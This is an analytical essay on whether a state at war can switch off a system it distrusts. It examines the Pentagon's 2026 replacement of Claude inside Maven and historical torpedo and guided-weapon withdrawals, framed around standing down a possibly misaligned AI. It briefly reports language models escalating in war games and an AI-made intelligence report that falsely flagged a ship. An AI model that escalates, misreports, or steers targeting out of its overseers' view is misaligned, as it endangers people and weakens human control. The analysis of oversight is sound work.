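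Restricting Patriot would be most dangerous for a country in Ukraine's position, with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles arriving while its own jets are in the air. According to unconfirmed reports, a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down the first F-16 the country lost, in August 2024. Ukraine has kept using both Patriots and F-16s, and Patriot also stayed in service after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. If the reports are true, the Ukrainian case is a closer test of whether a state under attack can restrict the system. Any rules Ukraine made afterward to keep its missiles from hitting its own aircraft are not public.

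The Gettysburg case supports the same conclusion. More missile and drone attacks were likely, and the Navy responded with repairs and training but is not known to have limited the use of Aegis. Commanders under heavy attack would therefore probably still restrict a system that had shot down a friendly aircraft, but only in a particular lane, against a particular kind of target or for a few hours. They seem unlikely to issue an order as broad as the Air Force's in 2003 unless attacks have almost stopped or the system is killing more of its own side than it saves.

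## How the Pentagon replaced an AI model during a war

In 2026 the Pentagon removed Claude, a language model that staffs used inside the Maven Smart System, because of a dispute over terms of use with Anthropic, the company that makes it. The Pentagon had not found Claude unreliable, whereas the Army and Navy responded to Patriot and Aegis after those systems had hit the wrong aircraft. Other companies' models replaced Claude during the war with Iran, while Maven kept running.

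### The dispute

The Pentagon wanted to be free to put any AI model it bought to any lawful use. It said a vendor that restricted lawful uses would insert itself into the chain of command and put troops at risk, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic accepted most military uses of its AI model, Claude, but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

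Anthropic therefore had more doubts about Claude than the Pentagon did. Three days before the break, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the model had "exquisite capabilities", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

Pentagon officials worried about Anthropic's control over its model, Claude. After US forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took the question as a warning that a guardrail might stop the software during the next raid. In a March 2 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation,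 and that the model might contain hidden biases.

That resembles a fear of misalignment, except that the wrong aim would have come from the company. There was little evidence for it. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and cannot alter or shut down a model it has delivered. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If so, replacing Claude with another company's black box did little to reduce the technical risk.

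### From the order to the last use

On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3. A Pentagon memo then set a 180-day limit, which ran out at the start of September.

The military kept using Claude against Iran. Capital Brief relayed a Washington Post report that Claude, used through Maven, was still a key part of the campaign and helped find and rank targets. The 38-day bombing campaign was under way by March 2, so it ended by about April 8. The Pentagon therefore had access to Claude throughout the heaviest bombing and probably did most of the replacement work afterward.

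OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the February order, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon cleared more vendors in May, but clearance alone did not give analysts a working model. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements.

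On September 10, Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on October 5 that Pentagon officials had confirmed that all use had ended. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) put the delay at about two months, but October 5 was about five weeks after the deadline.

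Some parts of the government, including the Marine Corps, stopped much sooner. For *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, Rozouvan and Barton interviewed the colonel in charge of the relevant project.

| Who stopped using Claude | Time after the order of February 27 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The Treasury | About a week | District court |
| The Marine Corps, within Maven | Three weeks at most, if practice matched the colonel's statement | Rozouvan and Barton |
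| About 90% of the Pentagon's classified work | 28 weeks | Vincent |
| The whole Pentagon | 31 weeks | BBC |

The Treasury was not fighting a war, but it probably also had less to undo. An agency whose staff mainly typed questions into a chatbot could just block access to it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the war from that of how deeply the military had built Claude into its systems.

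### What slowed the replacement

Most of the difficulty in replacing Claude came from what people had built around it. Deleting a language model is easy, and the Pentagon already had some practice in changing models because Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. Each new version replaces the old one completely, and the military and its cloud providers test it before use.

In March, Air Force Times reported that developers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build prompts and workflows inside Maven. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. A prompt is a written instruction to a model, and a workflow is a series of automated tasks in which each task uses the output of the one before. For example, a workflow might use a model to extract coordinates from a report and then send them to a map. If a new model writes the coordinates in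 a different format, the map may reject them or plot them in the wrong place.

Small differences between models add up in a long workflow. If each of five steps had a hypothetical 95% chance of working unchanged with the new model, the whole workflow would have a 77% chance. Engineers therefore have to retest the entire workflow, even if the new model is better at most tasks.

The replacements also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a new system in place of an existing one could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor spoke only of months. The Pentagon finished the whole change in just over seven months. Saunders may have been describing larger replacements than a new model inside an approved platform, or officials may have shortened the checks. If they did, faults that testers would have caught could appear later.

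Some staff delayed the change on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" it because they were still using Claude to create workflows. Developers did not want to lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, betting on a settlement before the deadline. A settlement was plausible, since on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" on contract language.

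A few tasks went back to people. One official said staff were using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had previously handled. This took longer, but nobody has reported that strike planning also moved to Excel.

Opinions of the replacements changed over the year. Before the order, a senior official said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* that competing models were "just behind" in specialized government work. In March, an IT contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

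Michael had led the dispute and had a strong reason to praise the replacements, but those models had also improved for six months. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the difference reflects the military's unclassified chatbot platform more than the models.

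### When Claude left Maven

Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that the BBC's sources said Claude was in use until early October, including in operations against Iran. The BBC report, published by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), identified Maven as the system through which the Pentagon had used Claude to analyze intelligence.

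Both accounts could be accurate if the late use of Claude was outside Maven. Claude was in several military systems, and a tenth of the classified work had not yet moved when Michael spoke. He may also have counted Maven as finished once Palantir offered a substitute, even if some teams kept their old workflows. But if the BBC's sources meant that analysts were still using Claude in Maven to find targets, Michael was wrong about the system that mattered most. The sources were anonymous, and Michael was speaking on the record about a change he had championed. Palantir had probably moved most of Maven by the summer, while some intelligence work stayed on Claude until the end.

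The two sides also had different reasons to describe the change as easy or hard. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that the change had not hindered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). His company sells Maven and would lose business if customers thought a change of model could disrupt it. A former defense official told the BBC that such tools are not plug and play and that removing them would be painful. Neither statement includes a measurement, such as the time staffs needed per target before and after the change.

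### What the courts did

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* reproduces the court's reasoning.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. They thought it would be a greater harm to make the military deal with an unwanted supplier of important technology during "an active military conflict". They did not decide whether the designation was legal.

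At that time the military was still using Claude by choice, and the judges did not want a court to force it to continue. The war therefore helped the government remove a system, although in other cases war is usually a reason to keep one running. The same reasoning would probably have protected a decision to keep Claude, because the judges deferred to the Pentagon's choice of supplier and did not ask whether commanders needed the model.

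On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two to one. This ruling relied more on the wording of a 2018 supply-chain security law, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains. The majority read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, even with good intentions. Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot stay with models "trapped in amber".

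The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" without first examining each use of Claude. It took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly restricts how customers use its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

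The courts' deference to the government during the war had limits. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She was applying a narrower law, and the D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute her reading of it. The courts disagreed about the motive, though. The D.C. majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, so her ruling did not require the military to keep using Claude.

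On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatened every defense contractor (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). A victory might let Anthropic compete for military work again, but the Pentagon would already have replaced the model by then.

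Courts often defer to the government on national security in peacetime too, so these rulings don't show how much the war affected the outcome. But they suggest that a supplier's lawsuit is unlikely to stop an official from quickly removing a system during a war.

### From one model to several

Until early 2026, Claude was the only advanced language model that the military could use in its classified systems. Michael called this reliance on one model a mistake, even apart from the dispute. A single supplier might withdraw or fall behind its competitors. He wanted several companies under the same terms because, he said, "I need redundancy."

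Having several approved suppliers should make the next replacement faster, because some of the contracting and security work would already be done. It helps less with prompts and workflows. Michael said the models had different strengths "depending on the mission". If staffs build their workflows around ChatGPT for one job and Grok for another, each job may still depend on a single model. To have a usable backup, a headquarters would need to run its important workflows on a second model regularly and compare the results.

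Such comparisons would also help detect faults, as any second system can. The Pentagon has not said whether it requires commands to make them.

### Hard to remove, or replaced without harm

The delays support the view that Claude was hard to remove. The president gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, but the Pentagon took 220 days and also missed its own 180-day deadline. The Pentagon kept using Claude for targeting after declaring its maker a threat to national security.

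If officials really believed that Anthropic might disable the model during an operation, this is a clear case of a government at war keeping a system it distrusted. Judge Lin did not think they believed it. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes little sense if he feared sabotage. If Lin is right, the Pentagon kept using a model it trusted while it looked for a supplier it preferred, and we can learn little from the case about how officials act when they distrust a system.

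The Pentagon changed models in just over seven months, during a war, and no failed mission or wrongful strike is publicly known to have resulted. This supports the view that the replacement was easy, and it is significant evidence against the claim that a military cannot remove embedded AI during a conflict. But the lack of known harm is only weak evidence that the change did none, because much of the work is classified and the military has been unable to say whether AI helped choose the target of a particular strike. Slower staff work or a slightly worse list of targets might never become public.

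Seven months is also a poor estimate of how quickly the Pentagon could have acted. Nobody there thought Claude was giving bad advice, some staff expected a settlement, and the old model stayed available while engineers prepared the new ones. An urgent safety problem would have removed most of those reasons for delay. But the Pentagon also had advantages, since competitors had models of nearly the same quality, and Amodei offered to help with the transition and said troops should not lose important tools during major combat.

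The case is good evidence that a state at war can replace one language model with another if it has months and keeps the old model running in the meantime. It is much weaker evidence about how a state could respond if it suspected its model was misaligned. A commander who thought Claude was steering staff toward the wrong targets could not sensibly leave it in that role for another seven months. They would have to restrict it at once, for example by letting it summarize documents but not rank targets, and accept slower work until a replacement was ready.

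The Pentagon kept using Maven while it replaced an AI model. Staffs still had the shared map, the sensor feeds and the computer-vision models, and Palantir remained the supplier. Standing down Maven would take all of that away at once, and no other platform is ready to replace it.

The Pentagon also did not switch off every language model. If language models made targeting five times faster, as an intelligence official estimated, a command without any of them would do that work at a fifth of the speed. Having several suppliers would not prevent this slowdown if commanders came to suspect the same flaw in every model they had approved. That could happen, since all five models in the war games by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tended to escalate. Commanders would then have no trusted model to switch to, and people would have to take back much more of the work.

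## Wartime cases in which a faulty system was switched off

A military with no trusted replacement may still be able to stop using a weapon if something older and simpler will do. In the Second World War, the American and German navies each turned off the most sophisticated part of their torpedoes in the middle of a submarine campaign. Ukraine has stopped using guided weapons that Russian jamming made ineffective. These cases count against the claim that a state at war cannot switch off a system it distrusts, though most of the weapons contained no AI.

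### The American magnetic exploder

American submarines entered the war in December 1941 with the Mark 14 torpedo. Warships had armored sides and watertight compartments, so engineers designed the Mark 14 to run beneath a ship and explode a few feet below the keel. A steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and the torpedo's Mark 6 exploder used that disturbance to trigger the warhead. A second mechanism fired the warhead if the torpedo struck the hull. The size of the disturbance varies with latitude, as the U.S. Naval Institute explains, so the exploder behaved differently in different seas.

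Captains reported failures almost at once. On December 24, 1941, the Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and hit nothing, according to the US Navy history *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017). In April 1943 the Tunney fired ten at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven were on course to hit but exploded early, lightly damaging one carrier.

The Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the torpedoes, first blamed the captains because it believed the weapon had passed its tests. But torpedoes were expensive, and the Navy had never fired a production model at a real target before the war. In exercises, a camera replaced the magnetic sensor, and testers counted a run as a success if the torpedo passed under the ship, which a torpedo running much too deep would also have done.

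A shortage of torpedoes made the fault harder to find. In 1942 submarines used about 160 torpedoes a month, while factories made about 60 of the new Mark 14s. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports that the Navy encouraged captains to fire only one or two at each target.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had crews fire torpedoes into nets. The tests showed that the torpedoes ran about ten feet deeper than set. By then the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes with little result, and the Navy had removed several captains for supposed incompetence. When crews corrected the depth, many more torpedoes exploded early or failed to explode, because the depth fault had been hiding faults in the exploder.

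Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder asked permission to turn it off, and their superiors refused. Some turned it off anyway, and in their reports they exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Turning it off probably improved their results, but the false reports would have made it harder for anyone ashore to compare torpedoes fired with the magnetic exploder on and off.

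Lockwood later took command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines. He took his captains' reports, along with decoded Japanese messages that mentioned early explosions, to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet's commander. Nimitz quickly agreed. On June 24, 1943, 18 months after the Sargo's failed attacks, he ordered the magnetic exploders deactivated. According to Defense Media Network, many of Lockwood's captains had already turned theirs off. The order only restricted the torpedo, which stayed in service with contact firing.

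Contact firing turned out to be faulty too. The torpedo was most likely to fail when it struck a ship squarely, which captains had regarded as the perfect shot. Lockwood ordered more tests, including shots into cliffs, and crews aimed for glancing hits until engineers fixed the mechanism. The Mark 14 became reliable only in early 1944. Turning off the magnetic exploder still helped, because it stopped the early explosions.

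Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who led submarines based in Australia and did not answer to Nimitz, kept using the magnetic exploder for several more months. He stopped around the end of 1943, when a new superior, Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, ordered him to. Christie had helped develop the exploder, and he probably kept it because he was attached to his own design. Military need can't explain why he continued after Nimitz's command had stopped, since both commands were fighting the same enemy with the same torpedo.

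### German torpedoes before and after Norway

Germany's own magnetic exploder, called a pistol, showed faults within days of the war's start in September 1939. On September 14 the submarine U-39 fired three torpedoes at the British aircraft carrier Ark Royal. All three exploded short of the ship, and the plumes of water showed the carrier's escorts where to look. They sank U-39 and captured its crew, according to *Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010), a thesis based on German war diaries. Within a week the British sank U-27 after two of its torpedoes also exploded early.

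Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered crews on September 17 to use only contact firing. Few could obey, because dockyards set each pistol to one type of firing before a voyage and crews couldn't change it at sea. On October 2 the fleet began to receive a switch that let crews choose the type. When the navy's torpedo directorate announced that it had fixed the magnetic pistol, Dönitz allowed magnetic firing again. Failures increased, and he restored the ban.

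The worst failures came in April 1940, when U-boats supported the invasion of Norway. Nedelchev reports in *The Norwegian Operation and the Torpedo Crisis* that magnetic pistols often went off early, so on April 11 Dönitz told crews to rely more on contact firing. Four days later Günther Prien, one of his best captains, fired eight contact torpedoes at stationary British troopships and hit nothing. Dönitz then settled on magnetic firing except near the fjords, where local magnetism disturbed the pistol. On April 20 Prien met a convoy of ten transports but did not attack, because he no longer trusted his four remaining torpedoes.

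U-boats made 38 attacks during the operation, and the 13 ocean-going boats sank one freighter. Dönitz thought working torpedoes would have sunk at least 20 ships. His superior, Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, had a dissent added to Dönitz's war diary, attributing 41.8% of the failures to ordinary misses caused by long ranges, small fast targets and poor light.

Dönitz's estimate looks too high. Nedelchev puts torpedo failures at 30 to 35% of attacks, or 11 to 13 of the 38, and a better torpedo would not have helped in attacks that failed for other reasons. But the torpedo was clearly bad. Tests in May showed that the contact pistol also failed often. The navy had approved it in peacetime after two shots, both only partly successful.

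Germany withdrew the magnetic pistol in 1940 and did not bring one back until 1943, according to NavWeaps, but Nedelchev dates the improved version to December 1942. Engineers fixed the worst faults within about a month of the Norwegian campaign. Wright notes that they had time to do this because the battered fleet was doing little fighting, though the torpedoes' depth control remained unreliable until 1942.

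Contact firing was good enough for a long campaign. German and Italian submarines sank 1,904 ships between September 1939 and August 1942, before the new magnetic pistol arrived, according to a count cited by Wright. But contact firing took more torpedoes. In the first half of 1942, a single torpedo was enough to sink only about 40% of the ships, according to Nedelchev.

British submarines operating off Norway used simple contact pistols and sank 18 merchant ships in five weeks. Better depth control and easier targets explain some of the difference between their record and that of the German U-boats. Still, a commander who saw both records would have had little reason to fear giving up magnetic firing.

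### Guided weapons that Ukraine gave up

Russian jamming has forced Ukraine to make similar decisions. In 2024 The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments of GPS-guided American weapons.

| Weapon | Measured results | What Ukraine did |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur artillery shell | Hits fell from over 50% in early 2023 to under 10% within months | Stopped using it in 2023 |
| JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs | Misses of 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile within weeks, then over 60% hits for much of the year | Installed a fix and kept it |
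| Guided HIMARS rockets | Misses of 50 feet or more under jamming | Kept them, attacked jammers first, and asked for unguided rockets |
| GLSDB, a ground-launched bomb | Ineffective in trials | Waited for the Americans to modify it |

Gunners at first needed about two Excalibur shells for each hit, and later more than ten. The later figure is uncertain because they were firing far fewer shells by then and observers did not see where many of them landed. Excalibur also required lengthy calculations and programming, so ordinary shells were the obvious substitute. Most gunners had stopped using Excalibur before the United States ended deliveries.

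William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that people fighting for their lives will "try it three times and then they just throw it aside". Three tries is a crude test, but it detects a fault this large fairly well. A shell that hits 50% of the time has a 12.5% chance of missing three times in a row, while one that hits 10% of the time has a 73% chance.

If the JDAM loses GPS, its own motion sensors can still bring it within about 30 meters of the target instead of 5, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. Many of the early misses in Ukraine were much larger, so this backup evidently did not always work. Ukraine kept the weapon because the manufacturer improved it within about three months.

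When jamming has made Ukraine distrust its weapons, it has often responded by using more AI. By late 2024 it was using dozens of AI-assisted systems so that drones could reach targets without a pilot's signal, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. If those systems became unreliable, only units near the front could switch to drones controlled by fiber-optic cable.

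### The search for an AI-enabled case

The closest documented case since 2022 involves the Altius, an Anduril drone that can fly a whole mission by itself. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, stopped using it in 2024 after drones lost their connections and missed their targets, according to Militarnyi's *SSU Abandons Altius Attack Drones after Failures at Front*. Anduril replied that the drones had hit many Russian targets. It told Reuters that the failures the agency had documented were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests.

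The SSU complained about reliability, and the reported faults could have come from the radio link rather than learned software. Other Ukrainian forces may not have shared its judgment. Britain later announced a £30 million package of Altius drones for Ukraine (Jennings, *UK to supply Altius UASs to Ukrainian armed forces*).

Helsing's HX-2 is a weaker example, because at most Ukraine paused its purchases. In January 2026, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* relayed a Bloomberg report of failed takeoffs and falling demand. Helsing denied that Ukraine had suspended orders. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, the company said that one unit had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones after testing them, and that Helsing was delivering several hundred a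 month. DW found a crew still flying the HX-2 later that year.

During the 2026 war with Iran, an intelligence report made with AI wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military began planning a response (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). It is not publicly known whether commanders withdrew the tool afterward.

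No public record seems to show a state at war withdrawing an AI-enabled system because it suspected the system was misaligned. Secrecy makes this weak evidence that it has never happened. Shabibi notes that the US still classifies the number of strikes that Maven assisted, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice if a command stopped using one of its models for a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) points out that no rule forces the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and publish the results after grave civilian harm.

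If, for example, each secret withdrawal had a one-in-five chance of becoming public, there would be about a one-in-three chance that five such withdrawals all stayed secret.

The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Ukrainian officials discussed the failure of American weapons because they wanted Washington to improve them, but they have less reason to publicize a fault in Ukraine's own software, since Russia could exploit it. Manufacturers have a reason to deny failures, and the Kyiv Independent reports that company publicity and military secrecy make the performance of Western drones hard to judge.

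### Five conditions for switching off

The documented cases have several features in common.

| Condition | Mark 14's magnetic exploder | German magnetic pistol | Excalibur | Altius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the failure visible? | Yes, but the cause took months to prove | Yes, within days | Yes, when someone watched the shell land | Yes |
| Was a substitute at hand? | Contact firing, which was also faulty | Contact firing, which was also faulty | Ordinary shells | Other drones |
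| Could crews disable one part? | Yes | Yes, once they had the switch | No, they gave up the whole shell | No, the SSU gave up the whole drone |
| Did removal expose anyone? | No, it probably made crews safer | No, it probably made crews safer | Perhaps slightly, through less accurate fire | Probably not |
| Who could order it? | The commander of each area | Dönitz | Gunners could simply stop, and Washington ended supply | The SSU |

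In every case, the failure was visible and a substitute was available, though the substitute did not have to be good. Contact firing was badly flawed in both navies, but it was already built into the torpedo and needed no new supplies. The SSU had plenty of other drones, since Ukrainian companies made 96% of the million that reached the front in 2024.

Being able to disable one part of a system helps but is not essential, as Excalibur shows. It means giving up less than the whole system, and in 1943 it let captains act without waiting for an order. Who had the authority to switch a system off mostly affected when it happened. Dönitz could issue his own ban in the third week of the war, while Lockwood needed Nimitz's consent, and Christie could refuse to follow either Lockwood or Nimitz.

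In all four cases, removing the weapon left nobody open to immediate attack, because it was an offensive weapon. A torpedo that exploded early could even reveal the submarine that had fired it. The strict limits on Patriot in 2003 did expose people, but Iraq was firing few missiles by then.

The replacement of Claude fits the list less well. Officials had a substitute and the authority to use it, but no visible failure prompted the decision. A government can therefore remove a working system if it has another motive. The four cases were chosen because someone switched off a weapon, so they cannot prove which conditions are necessary, and weapons that a military kept despite similar faults attract less attention.

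### Whether a command system is different

Someone who thinks AI is hard to stand down could reply that these cases all involved single weapons or parts of weapons. An exploder does one job, whereas Maven supports intelligence, targeting, logistics and reporting. Even if a system's ten functions each had an independent 90% chance of having a workable substitute, the chance of having substitutes for all ten would be only about 35%.

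That is a good argument against switching off the whole platform at short notice, but a weaker one against switching off a single model inside it, which is much more like turning off the magnetic exploder. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps turned off a failing algorithm and kept using Maven, though this was during an exercise, not a war. A fault in the shared data or the platform's core software would be harder to deal with, because it would affect every function and there may be no fallback like the contact pistol.

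A command system is also harder for individual users to abandon. In the Pacific and in Ukraine, many users stopped using the faulty equipment before their superiors acted, and a gunner could return to ordinary shells without the next battery doing the same. But a headquarters that stops using a shared map no longer sees its neighbors' reports, and they no longer see its own. Quiet refusal would therefore be much less practical, although officers could still ignore the system's recommendations.

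A command system may, however, be easier to give up than air defense in one respect, because staffs could still plan without it, though more slowly. One analyst told CBS News that a country could fight a war without AI, but that it would be "less desirable". He was giving an opinion about AI in general and did not estimate how much slower or more costly the fighting would be.

How easily users can see a system's failures may matter more than how many functions it performs. The Tunney's crew knew that their torpedoes had exploded early, and Ukrainian observers could see shells land in the wrong place. But an officer who receives a plausible list of targets from software cannot see which better targets it left out.
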